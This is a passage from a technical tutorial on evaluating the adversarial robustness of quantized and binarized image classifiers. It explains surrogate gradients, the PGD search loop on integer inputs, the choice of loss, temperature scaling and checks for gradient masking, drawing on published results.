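| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
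| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The choice of slope hardly matters for the shallow LeNet-5, but for ResNet-20, the deepest of the three, only the clipped version works well at both precisions. Yin and colleagues also took a well-trained 4-bit ResNet-20 and kept training it with slope 1 everywhere, at a tiny learning rate. The loss rose within 20 passes through the data, so the surrogate gradient was pushing the weights away from a good solution.

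These results concern training, but the reason for them also applies to attacks. A gradient that passes through saturated units includes effects that small changes do not have, and these errors multiply from layer to layer. Blocking the gradient at saturated units has drawbacks too. A large enough change to the input could bring a saturated unit back into range, but the blocked gradient does not reflect this. If most units in a layer are saturated, little of the gradient reaches the input.

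Rounding puts many units exactly at the edge of the range. In the example neuron, every value from 19.5 to 20.5 becomes 20, the code for zero. At this point `torch.clamp` has slope 1, while `torch.relu(y - 20) + 20` has slope 0. Both give the same outputs, so comparing the copy with the quantized network will not reveal the difference. `torch.clamp` is the better choice because a unit at 20.4 needs to rise by only a little over 0.1 to produce a different code.

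### The sign function in one-bit networks

Binarized networks, the extreme case of quantization, restrict weights and activations to +1 or −1. Instead of rounding, they use the sign function, which returns +1 for inputs of zero or more and −1 for negative ones. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) gives the sign function a surrogate slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. This is the slope of hard tanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. Letting the gradient through for inputs outside this range made training significantly worse. Later work still uses this surrogate, including *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026).

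*Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) justifies this slope by treating the network's outputs as random. Suppose a unit with input r between −1 and 1 outputs +1 with probability (r + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise. For r = 0.4 the probability of +1 is 0.7, so the average output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average equals r throughout this range, so its slope is 1, the same as the surrogate. A similar argument works for ordinary rounding. If 28.75 became 29 with probability 0.75 and 28 with probability 0.25, the average would be 28.75. But deployed networks do not round at random, and even if they did, the average output of one layer would not determine the average output of the next, because ReLU and clipping are not linear.

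The surrogate is also a much cruder approximation at one bit. A straight line differs from the rounding staircase by at most half a code, which is 0.2% of the full range at 8 bits, 3.3% at 4 bits and 50% at 1 bit. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) illustrates the effect with a small network of three hidden layers with 30 units each. It plots the scores of two classes as a single input varies, once with the sign function and once with hard tanh in its place. The relation between the two scores differs widely between the two versions. In the second version, hard tanh also replaces the sign function in the forward pass, which is the one-bit equivalent of deleting the rounding. Keeping the sign function in the forward pass corrects the scores, but the slopes remain crude.

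A tester who rebuilds a binarized network must also get the scale of the values right. Multiplying the input of a sign function by 10 never changes its output, so the network's software may omit such a factor. In the copy, however, the factor would turn 0.5 into 5, which is outside the range where the surrogate slope is 1, so the unit would block the gradient.

### Softer staircases

A slope of 1 ignores how close a value is to the next jump. Some researchers prefer a smooth curve that follows the staircase more closely. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, give a formula for one:

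ψ_T(x) = −ω + Δ Σ Φ((x − θ_k)/T)

Here −ω is the lowest output, Δ is the height of a step, the θ_k are the positions of the jumps, and Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The temperature T sets how gradual each jump is. As T approaches 0, the curve approaches the hard staircase. For steps of height and width 1, the formula gives these slopes well inside the range:

| Temperature T | Slope at a jump | Slope midway between jumps |
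|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.00003 |

At T = 0.5 the soft staircase is practically the same as the straight-through estimator. At T = 0.1 it is close to the real staircase, and its slope is likewise almost zero midway between jumps. The backward pass multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, so a path through several units midway between jumps contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while the contribution of a path through units near jumps can grow by a factor of up to 4 per layer. *AdaSTE* (2021), a method for training networks with binary weights, addresses the same problem for tanh, a smooth substitute for the sign function, by increasing the slope where it is nearly zero.

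In exchange, a soft staircase gives better information about small changes. Suppose brightening a pixel raises two hidden values, a₁ and a₂, by equal amounts, and a score equals 2·Round(a₁) − Round(a₂). If a straight line of slope 1 replaces the rounding, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, so brightening the pixel should raise the score. Now let a₁ = 5.0, midway between jumps, and a₂ = 5.49, just below one. The soft staircase at T = 0.25 gives a negative gradient, about 2 · 0.43 − 1.60 = −0.74. If both values rise by 0.1, only a₂ jumps and the score falls by 1, which matches the sign of the soft staircase's gradient. If both rise by 1, the score rises by 1, as the straight line predicts. The better surrogate therefore depends on how far the attack will move.

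Schoenbauer and colleagues argue that the choice of surrogate hardly matters for training weights. They list 15 surrogates from earlier papers that are more complicated than a straight line or a clip. They prove that a large class of such surrogates trains a network almost the same way as the straight-through estimator, provided that the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted when using plain gradient descent. Adam, which adapts its own step sizes, needs no such adjustment. They confirm this for 2-bit weights on a small digit classifier and on ResNet50.

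Their proof works because a quantized weight affects the network only when it crosses from one code to the next. Between crossings, a different surrogate changes how fast the stored weight moves, and the adjustments make up for that. They state that the proof does not cover rounding activations, and the two-value example shows why it would not work for attacks. In an attack, the rounding happens in hidden layers, where each unit has its own slope, so a different surrogate can change the direction the input moves as well as its speed.

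### How far the theory applies to attacks

Most theory about the straight-through estimator explains why it can train weights. For a single training example, the loss is a staircase in the weights, with zero gradient between jumps. But the jumps are in different places for each example, so the average loss over all possible examples is smooth and has a true gradient. Yin and colleagues studied a small network with one layer of on/off units and normally distributed inputs. They proved that, on average, small steps against the estimator's gradient reduce this smooth loss if the estimator uses the slope of ReLU or clipped ReLU. With a slope of 1 everywhere, the guarantee fails near certain local minima.

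This proof assumes unlimited data. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, gave the first guarantee for a finite number of examples, in a network with one-bit weights and activations. For inputs with n values, a number of examples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the weights over training to approach the right weights. The guarantee for the latest weights requires a number proportional to n⁴. The proofs again assume normally distributed inputs, and in experiments with other inputs, training could fail unless the network normalized its values.

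An attack has no such average to rely on, because it works on one image at a time. The loss for that image is a step function of the pixels, so there is no nonzero true gradient for the surrogate to approximate. Ichikawa and colleagues study a setting a little closer to an attack, quantizing the inputs as well as the weights of a linear model, but they too examine how the weights change during training. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) recounts another justification, that the straight-through estimator is on average a first-order approximation of the true gradient. This justification applies to variables that a model draws at random, and a deployed quantized network does not draw its values at random.

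One recent result does carry over to inputs, though only for a very simple network. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, considers one layer of on/off units whose weights all start at zero. Training with slope 1 then keeps the weights of every unit proportional to a single vector u, and the network's label for an input x depends only on the sign of u·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by u. Ying proves that, if the layer is wide enough, the surrogate gradient is the exact gradient of a different loss, which has no poor local minima. The same formulas show that, with slope 1 at each unit, the gradient of the output with respect to x is u. Moving along u or directly against it is the quickest way to change the label, so the surrogate gives the ideal attack direction even though the true gradient is zero.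 This works because the network acts as a linear classifier, which is generally no longer true with a second hidden layer.

For deeper networks, the main support for using a slope of 1 is that rounding moves a value by at most half a code. If the value before rounding rises by d codes, the rounded value therefore rises by between d − 1 and d + 1. For a rise of 10 codes, a slope of 1 is wrong by at most 10%. For a rise of 0.2 codes, the rounded value either stays the same or rises by a whole code, so the average slope is 0 or 5. The next layer adds up many such values, and their errors partly cancel. The surrogate should therefore be most reliable when an attack can shift hidden values by several codes, and least reliable for a small radius or very few bits. This bound applies to one rounding step at a time, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a whole network.

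## Running the search and checking its results

With a surrogate gradient, a tester can run PGD on the float copy much as on any differentiable network. However, the quantized network accepts only whole-number inputs, and only its output determines whether a candidate is a counterexample.

### The loop

Take an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, its correct label l, a radius r in the same units and a step size α. The search then runs as follows:

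1. Run the original image on the quantized network. If the label is already wrong, there is nothing to search for.
2. Set the working image x to the original image, or to a random point within the radius.
3. Round x to whole pixel values, feed the result to the float copy and compute the loss for label l.
4. Run the backward pass to get the slope of the loss for every pixel.
5. Add α to each pixel of x with a positive slope and subtract α from each pixel with a negative slope.
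6. Project: move any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the nearest end. The range runs from the original value minus r to the original value plus r, cut off at 0 and 255.
7. Replay: run the rounded x on the quantized network. If the label is wrong, stop, because x is a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 3 until the steps are used up.

Step 5 uses only the sign of each slope, not its size. The radius limits each pixel separately, so if the loss were linear in the pixels, moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction of its slope would raise the loss most, even where the slope is small.

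Huang and colleagues run the search on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. They use seven steps of size r/7 and the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the network gives the correct label probability p. The steps add up to r, so a pixel just reaches the edge of its range if its slope keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign differs in one step, the pixel ends 5r/7 from where it started. A search that starts from the original image therefore can't overshoot the radius, and the projection only has to keep pixels between 0 and 255.

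Replaying after every step takes just one extra forward pass each time and avoids the common mistake of keeping only the last image, which isn't necessarily the best one. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and noted that many return only the last image. The tester should replay every candidate, whatever label the float copy gives it.

### Small steps on an integer grid

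Steps 3 and 7 round x without overwriting it. If the program instead stored the rounded image after every step, small steps would vanish. With r = 3, each step is 0.43, so a pixel at 128 moves to 128.43 and rounds back to 128. The search tests the original image seven times and reports that it found nothing. Larger radii suffer too:

| Radius | Step (r/7) | Step after rounding | Largest change in seven steps |
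|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 1.71 | 2 | 12 |
| 16 | 2.29 | 2 | 14 |

At radii of 8 and 16, the search would find counterexamples but never reach the outer part of the allowed range.

The remedy is to keep x real-valued and round it only on the way into the network. This rounding also needs a surrogate gradient, so `round_ste` from the earlier code goes in front of the copy. With r = 3, the copy then receives a pixel that keeps rising from 128 as 128, 129, 129, 130, 130, 131 and 131. The pixel reaches the edge, although some backward passes repeat an earlier one because the rounded image has not changed. Whole-number steps are an alternative, since three steps of 1 reach the same edge with no repeats.

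Attacks on ordinary floating-point classifiers must also produce whole-number pixel values, because image files store whole numbers. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published tools and converted their adversarial examples back into valid images. For 14 of the tools, some examples stopped working. On ImageNet photographs, the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool's fell from 100% to 23%. Both attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they end close to the border between two classes, where rounding can easily undo the label change. The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that takes whole-number steps, stayed at 100%.

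In the study, a single-step attack on digits used a step of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 76.5 pixel levels. Changing the step to 76/255, a whole number of levels, removed the loss entirely. Exact solvers were also affected. In a demonstration on 100 digit images, MIPVerify produced adversarial examples for 42%, and none survived conversion.

### Translating the radius into input codes

Most software rescales an image before passing it to the network, and the rules vary. Bu and colleagues list three for well-known image classifiers: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus an average, where i is the pixel value. A radius of 4 pixel levels becomes 0.016, 0.031 or 4 in the rescaled image, so a radius copied from one program to another can be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

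The quantized network then converts the rescaled value to a code with its own input scale and zero point. Suppose the software divides pixels by 255, and the input has scale 0.01 and zero point 10, as in the example neuron. With a radius of 4, a pixel at 128 may take any value from 124 to 132:

- Pixel 124 becomes 0.486, which gives 58.6 before rounding and code 59.
- Pixel 128 becomes 0.502, which gives 60.2 and code 60.
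- Pixel 132 becomes 0.518, which gives 61.8 and code 62.

The allowed codes are therefore 59 to 62, one below the original and two above. Converting the radius instead of the endpoints gives 4/255/0.01 = 1.57, which rounds to 2 and allows codes 58 to 62. Code 58 can come only from pixel values 122 and 123, which are outside the radius, so a counterexample that used it would be false. Huang and colleagues avoid this error by quantizing the upper and lower bounds when they specify the allowed inputs for their solver.

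It is safer still to search over pixel values and let the copy do the rescaling and input quantization, because every candidate is then an image that a file can store. In this example, each input code covers two or three consecutive pixel values, so many one-level changes to a pixel have no effect on the network.

### What a replay proves

The tester can check that a candidate consists of whole numbers, lies within the radius and gets a wrong label from the quantized network. These checks don't depend on how the search found the candidate, so a crude gradient, a badly chosen loss or an error in the float copy can make the search miss counterexamples but cannot make a false one pass the replay. The result holds for the software and processor used in the replay.

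Checks on floating-point networks are less clear-cut, as the rules of the annual competition for verification tools show. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance. This enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a network robust while another found a counterexample that the rules accepted. In 2026, the organizers ignored the tools' reported outputs and ran each submitted input themselves in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output met its condition only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize tools that had called the network robust. Ladner and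 colleagues concede that inputs very close to a border may still change category depending on the details of the arithmetic.

For a quantized network, integer comparisons replace these tolerances, and the only remaining borderline case is an exact tie. If the final scores are 8-bit codes, they can take only 256 values, so the correct class can tie with another. The label then depends on how the software breaks ties, so the replay should use the product's rule.

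A failed search, by contrast, does not show whether an image is vulnerable. If a search finds counterexamples for 30 of 100 images, at least 30 are vulnerable and the other 70 are undecided. The loss reached in a failed search does not decide these cases either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small floating-point classifiers. Among the classifiers trained to resist attacks, the average loss rose in much the same way even when their robustness differed substantially.

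### Restarts

A search that always starts from the original image follows the same path every time. Starting each run from a random point within the radius lets the search try different paths, and the tester counts an image as vulnerable if any run succeeds. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, measured the benefit on one-bit networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They used a radius of 8, a step size of 2 and 20 steps per run. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks still classified correctly after the attack.

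| Network | Numbers restricted to one bit | 1 random start | 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | weights | 26.98 | 17.91 |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 8.57 | 1.94 |
| VGG-16 | none | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | weights | 47.32 | 38.49 |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 78.01 | 59.26 |

Restarts exposed many more vulnerable images, but even after 400 gradient steps per image, the fully binarized VGG-16 still appeared far more robust than its floating-point counterpart. Most of this robustness was false, since Gupta and Ajanthan removed almost all that remained in the one-bit networks by rescaling the final scores (temperature scaling). When restarts expose few additional vulnerable images, the cause may be a fault that all the runs share.

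Random starts also require a longer path than the one Huang and colleagues use. A pixel that starts at one edge of its range needs 14 steps of r/7 to reach the other. Durgule takes 20 steps of r/4 from each of three random starts, enough to cross the range twice. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses ten steps and two step sizes, r/4 and r/10, with five starts for each step size.

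### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy can fail when the network is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_l − 1) · ∇z_l + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where z_l and p_l are the score and probability of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes i. As p_l approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. The sign step makes up for small slopes, but not for slopes that the computer has rounded to exactly zero.

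A float copy's gradient can vanish if the tester feeds the final scores into the loss as integer codes. Suppose the scores have scale 0.1 and the correct class leads its only serious rival by 30 codes. The real lead is 3, which gives the correct class a probability of about 95%. If the loss uses the codes, the lead becomes 30 and the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹³, so a 32-bit float rounds it to 1. The first term of the gradient is then zero, and the search stops pushing the correct score down. With a lead of 110 codes, the second term is zero as well and the search stops entirely. Converting the codes to real scores with s(q − z) prevents this.

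A margin loss doesn't use probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's version is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as confidence grows. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed dividing this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The result, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), stays the same if all scores are multiplied by a constant. They compared the losses on 43 floating-point models trained to resist attacks. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so replacing cross-entropy with either loss exposed about four more vulnerable images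 per hundred.

### Step schedules and the current standard

Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. This lowered the average accuracy further, to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53% for the three losses, a smaller drop than changing the loss produced.

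The step-size schedule can stall on an integer grid. At a radius of 4, the step size falls from 8 to 0.5 after four halvings. Below 0.5, few rounded pixels change in any one step, so the loss often stays the same and the rule halves the step size again. A lower limit of about one pixel level would prevent this.

Auto-PGD is the core of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein offered as a minimal test for new defences. AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes with a version of DLR, a third gradient attack, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack still determines the ranking on RobustBench, a widely used list of robust models. They criticize it for testing a single radius and for not showing how close it comes to the worst case. Their alternative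 looks for the smallest successful change to each image and combines several attacks within a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes. For changes limited pixel by pixel, the 12,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models that they had not used to design the combination.

By the same count, the seven steps of Huang and colleagues take 14 passes, almost 300 times fewer than the smallest of these budgets. That is reasonable for a quick search backed by an exact solver, but far too few to support a claim that a network is robust. To help decide whether a search is long enough, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate.

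These standards come from work on floating-point networks, and the tools that implement them return real-valued images. A tester can run the tools on the float copy, but must then round the images and replay them on the quantized network. Square Attack needs no gradient and can run on the quantized network directly if the device reveals its scores. Results also depend on the software. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, and they traced such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

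## When the surrogate gradient misleads the search

A search fails either because no counterexample exists within the radius or because the gradient led the search away from one. A surrogate gradient can point in the wrong direction, and any gradient can shrink to zero during backpropagation to the input.

### A step in the wrong direction

Take a network with a single input x. The score of the correct class exceeds that of its only rival by the margin

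m(x) = 3·Round(0.28x) − 2·Round(0.4x)

and the label is correct while m(x) is above 0. The original input is x = 3 and the radius is 1, which leaves three inputs to check:

| x | 0.28x | Rounded | 0.4x | Rounded | Margin m(x) | Margin without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1 | 1.60 | 2 | −1 | 0.16 |

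The input x = 4 is a counterexample, but if each rounding step is given a slope of 1, the slope of the margin is 3 · 0.28 − 2 · 0.4 = +0.04. To lower the margin, the search therefore decreases x to 2, where the label is still correct, and stays there. Searching a copy without rounding also fails, because its margin is 0.04x, which is positive for all three inputs, so the copy has no counterexample.

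As in the earlier example with two hidden values, the straight line is accurate only over longer distances. If x rises by 25, the margin rises by 1, or 0.04 per unit. Within the radius, only the jump of the second rounded value at x = 3.75 matters, and it lowers the margin by 2. The soft staircase at T = 0.25 has a slope of −0.07 here, so the search moves to x = 4.

A random start would also help in this example, because any start above 3.5 rounds to 4 and succeeds immediately. With hundreds of pixels, a random start is much less likely to land on a counterexample. In a larger network, the sign is most likely to be wrong where large effects almost balance, as 0.84 and 0.80 do here.

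*Attacking the Spike* (2022) tested how the choice of surrogate slope affects attacks on spiking neural networks, whose units send a pulse only when their input passes a threshold. It left the forward pass unchanged and tried seven slopes in the backward pass. The best slope had a much higher success rate than the worst, and the worst slope varied between experiments. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), attackers commonly reuse the slope from training, which can make a network seem more secure than it is. That paper instead attacks each input with several slopes until one succeeds. A tester of a quantized network can do the same, because the replay accepts a counterexample regardless of which slope produced it.

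### Scores that are too large

Very large scores make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, as in the earlier example where the tester fed integer codes into the loss. One-bit networks can have this problem even when the tester makes no mistake, because their weights of +1 and −1 are much larger in magnitude than typical floating-point weights and can produce very large final scores.

*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) found that scores were about four times larger in a binarized digit classifier than in a full-precision one. It compared the effect to defensive distillation, which divides the scores by a temperature T during training but not afterwards, so the deployed network's scores are T times larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had shown that attacks on distilled networks failed because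 32-bit floats rounded the gradient to zero, and that dividing the scores by T restored the gradient.

Galloway and colleagues trained full-precision networks, binarized networks, and binarized networks with a small learned factor that shrinks the activations. Both binarized versions kept their first layer in floating point. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step whose length equals the attack radius, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the attack once with the network's own gradient and once with the gradient of a substitute model trained on the network's outputs. The table gives the largest networks' accuracy after each attack, in percent.

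| Network | Attack with its own gradient | Attack images from a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binarized | 78 | 39 |
| Binarized, with learned factor | 16 | 54 |

An attacker who has the network's weights should do at least as well as one who has only a substitute. Against the plain binarized network, the attacker with the weights does worse, so the network's 78% is false robustness. With the learned factor, the figure drops to 16%, about the same as at full precision.

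Galloway and colleagues recognized this masking but still considered better robustness to some attacks a benefit of binarization. After 1,000 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack aimed at particular wrong labels, their binarized networks still classified 19% of images correctly, while the full-precision networks had dropped to 0% much earlier. They suspected a second kind of masking, caused by gradients that change abruptly from one input to the next, and expected it to be harder to overcome.

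### Temperature scaling

Gupta and Ajanthan's one-bit networks still looked robust after 20 random restarts. To remove this false robustness, they multiply all the final scores by the same positive number β before computing the loss. This doesn't change which score is highest, so every input keeps its predicted label, and any counterexample also works on the original network.

In the earlier example, the lead is 110 and the gradient is exactly zero. Scaling by β = 0.05 reduces the lead to 5.5 and gives the rival a probability of 0.4%. The gradient is then small but nonzero, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

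A β that is too small also weakens the attack. The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and these probabilities become equal as β approaches 0. The search then moves towards every wrong class at once instead of the closest one. On a full-precision network trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 61.27% under PGD with a fixed β of 0.1, compared with 48.73% under PGD without scaling.

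Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in one of two ways:

- Network Jacobian scaling measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the input, averaged over 100 test images, and sets β to the inverse. (The measure is the mean singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all scores with respect to all pixels.) If necessary, it lowers β further to keep the probability of the correct class below 99%. For their ResNet-18 with one-bit weights the average response was 35.3, which gives a β of about 0.03.
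- Hessian norm scaling tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one for which the gradient reacts most strongly to small changes in the input.

For a single-step attack, the first method increased the time per image from 0.015 to 0.016 seconds and the second to 0.093 seconds.

The next table repeats the earlier results for one random start and adds three more networks and scaled PGD, with β chosen by the first method. The figures are again the percentage of test images still classified correctly.

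| Network | One-bit weights: PGD | Scaled PGD | One-bit weights and activations: PGD | Scaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.98 | 0.00 | 8.57 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 47.32 | 0.00 | 78.01 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.14 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.11 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 26.86 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

Without an attack, the fully binarized VGG-16 classifies 89.69% of images correctly. Ordinary PGD succeeded on only 13% of these correctly classified images, and scaled PGD on practically all of them. Changing the loss has much of the same effect. Auto-PGD with the scale-independent DLR loss reduced accuracy to 0.38% on this network and to 8.23% on the VGG-16 with one-bit weights.

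The sign function has the crudest surrogate gradient, and scaling the scores does not improve it, yet scaled PGD found a counterexample for almost every image. So at a radius of 8, the surrogate's directions were good enough, and unscaled PGD's failures came mainly from the loss. Scaled PGD even changed more labels than IProp, a layer-by-layer integer search that Khalil and colleagues designed because they distrusted the surrogate gradient. A smaller radius would be a harder test of the directions because there would be fewer counterexamples to find.

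Zero gradients explain only part of the improvement. Judging from the published averages, between 21% and 37% of the gradient's entries in the ResNet-18 with one-bit weights were exactly zero before scaling, and almost none were afterwards. In the fully binarized ResNet-18, almost no entries were zero even before scaling, yet scaling still reduced its accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. Scaling must have worked there mainly by changing the signs of entries, since β also changes how much each wrong class counts.

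Gupta and Ajanthan tested only one-bit networks, but they expected their method to expose false robustness at higher precision too, wherever gradients vanish in the same way. Gradients can also vanish in full-precision networks. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective.

### Rounded activations and gradient-free attacks

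Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, separated the effect of quantizing weights from that of quantizing activations. They trained image classifiers with 1 to 4 bits, quantizing either the weights alone or both, and always left the input and last layers in floating point. They compared the basic iterative method, which follows the surrogate gradient, with SPSA and ZOO, two gradient-free attacks that use only the network's outputs. SPSA changes all pixels at random and estimates a slope from the effect on the scores. ZOO shifts one pixel slightly up and down and compares the results. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

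| Network | Basic iterative method | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 66 | 16 | 56 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 6 | 0 | 83 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 6 | 0 | 73 |

The basic iterative method barely reduced the fully binarized network's accuracy from 79%, its level without an attack. SPSA, using the same radius, lowered it to 16%, so most of the apparent robustness was false. At 2 and 4 bits, the surrogate gradient worked as well as the true gradient did at full precision.

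ZOO failed on every network with quantized activations because it was measuring slopes on a staircase. In the example neuron, moving the first input code from 60 to 61 or 59 leaves the output at 29, so ZOO would measure a slope of zero. If a small shift crosses a jump, ZOO measures a very large slope instead. When only the weights are quantized, there is no staircase, and ZOO succeeded on every image.

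Gupta and Ajanthan's networks with one-bit weights masked their gradients, which seems to contradict Bernhard and colleagues. A network that quantizes only its weights needs no surrogate gradient, so a surrogate can't have caused this masking. The last layer is a more likely cause. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, and a last layer with weights of ±1 can produce very large scores. Their ImageNet experiments support this explanation. In those, they kept the first and last layers in floating point and rescaled the other layers with extra factors, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

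### Rounding after tanh

The function applied before rounding can also mask gradients. In 2018, Rakin and colleagues proposed defending networks by passing activations through tanh and then rounding them. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, rebuilt this defence with 2-bit activations and compared it with a network that uses ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. They trained all the networks on adversarial examples and tested them with PGD, first directly and then with attack images from a separately trained VGG-16. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

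| Network | No attack | PGD on the network itself | PGD images from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
| Tanh, 2-bit activations | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
| ReLU6, 2-bit activations | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

The tanh network looks 20 points more robust than the full-precision network under the direct attack. But images made without the tanh network's weights fool it more often than images made with them, and it does worse than the full-precision network against the images made without them. The ReLU6 network has the same number of bits and shows no masking. Lin and colleagues therefore attributed the masking to tanh, whose curve is nearly flat at both ends and so passes on very little gradient there. With BPDA, a tester can give tanh a steeper slope in the backward pass.

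### Checking a search for gradient masking

The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of combined networks, reports doubling the number of steps until the accuracy under attack stopped falling. In a pilot test on brain-signal classifiers, Rehman and Shafique's *AERIAL* (2026) found the same average accuracy, 37.36%, after 10, 20 and 50 steps. A plateau does not prove that the search works, because accuracy also stops falling when a search is stuck. More steps did not improve the attack on Gupta and Ajanthan's one-bit ResNet-18 either, even though the network's apparent robustness was false.

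Another check is to enlarge the radius. At a radius of 255, any image is allowed, including real images of other classes, so a working search should always succeed. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) applied this test to a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy fell from 14.48% at a radius of 50 to 2.07% at 100 and 0.00% at 255. If the classifier still labels some images correctly at 255, the search is faulty, but reaching zero doesn't prove that the search works at a small radius. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no sign of masking when they varied the radius, which they attributed to the random start. The one-input example also passes this test. With a radius of 2, the search moves down to x = 1, where the margin is 0, and finds a counterexample, but with a radius of 1 it still misses x = 4.

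Comparison with a black-box attack, which does not use the network's own gradient, is more revealing. If the black-box attack finds more counterexamples, the gradient attack is missing some that exist. Gupta and Ajanthan ran PGD on a full-precision network of the same design, and the resulting images fooled the one-bit networks more often than direct PGD did. The comparison is less informative if the black-box attack finds fewer counterexamples. ZOO did much worse than the gradient attack on 2-bit networks, but it relies on small shifts that would have failed whether or not the gradient was useful. SPSA and Square Attack are better choices for a quantized network.

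The tester can also inspect the gradient. If many of its entries are exactly zero, or the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the tester can rescale the scores or use a margin loss to fix this. If the gradient looks normal but a black-box attack still does better, the gradient may point in the wrong direction, and other surrogate slopes are worth trying.

### Does quantization make a network more robust?

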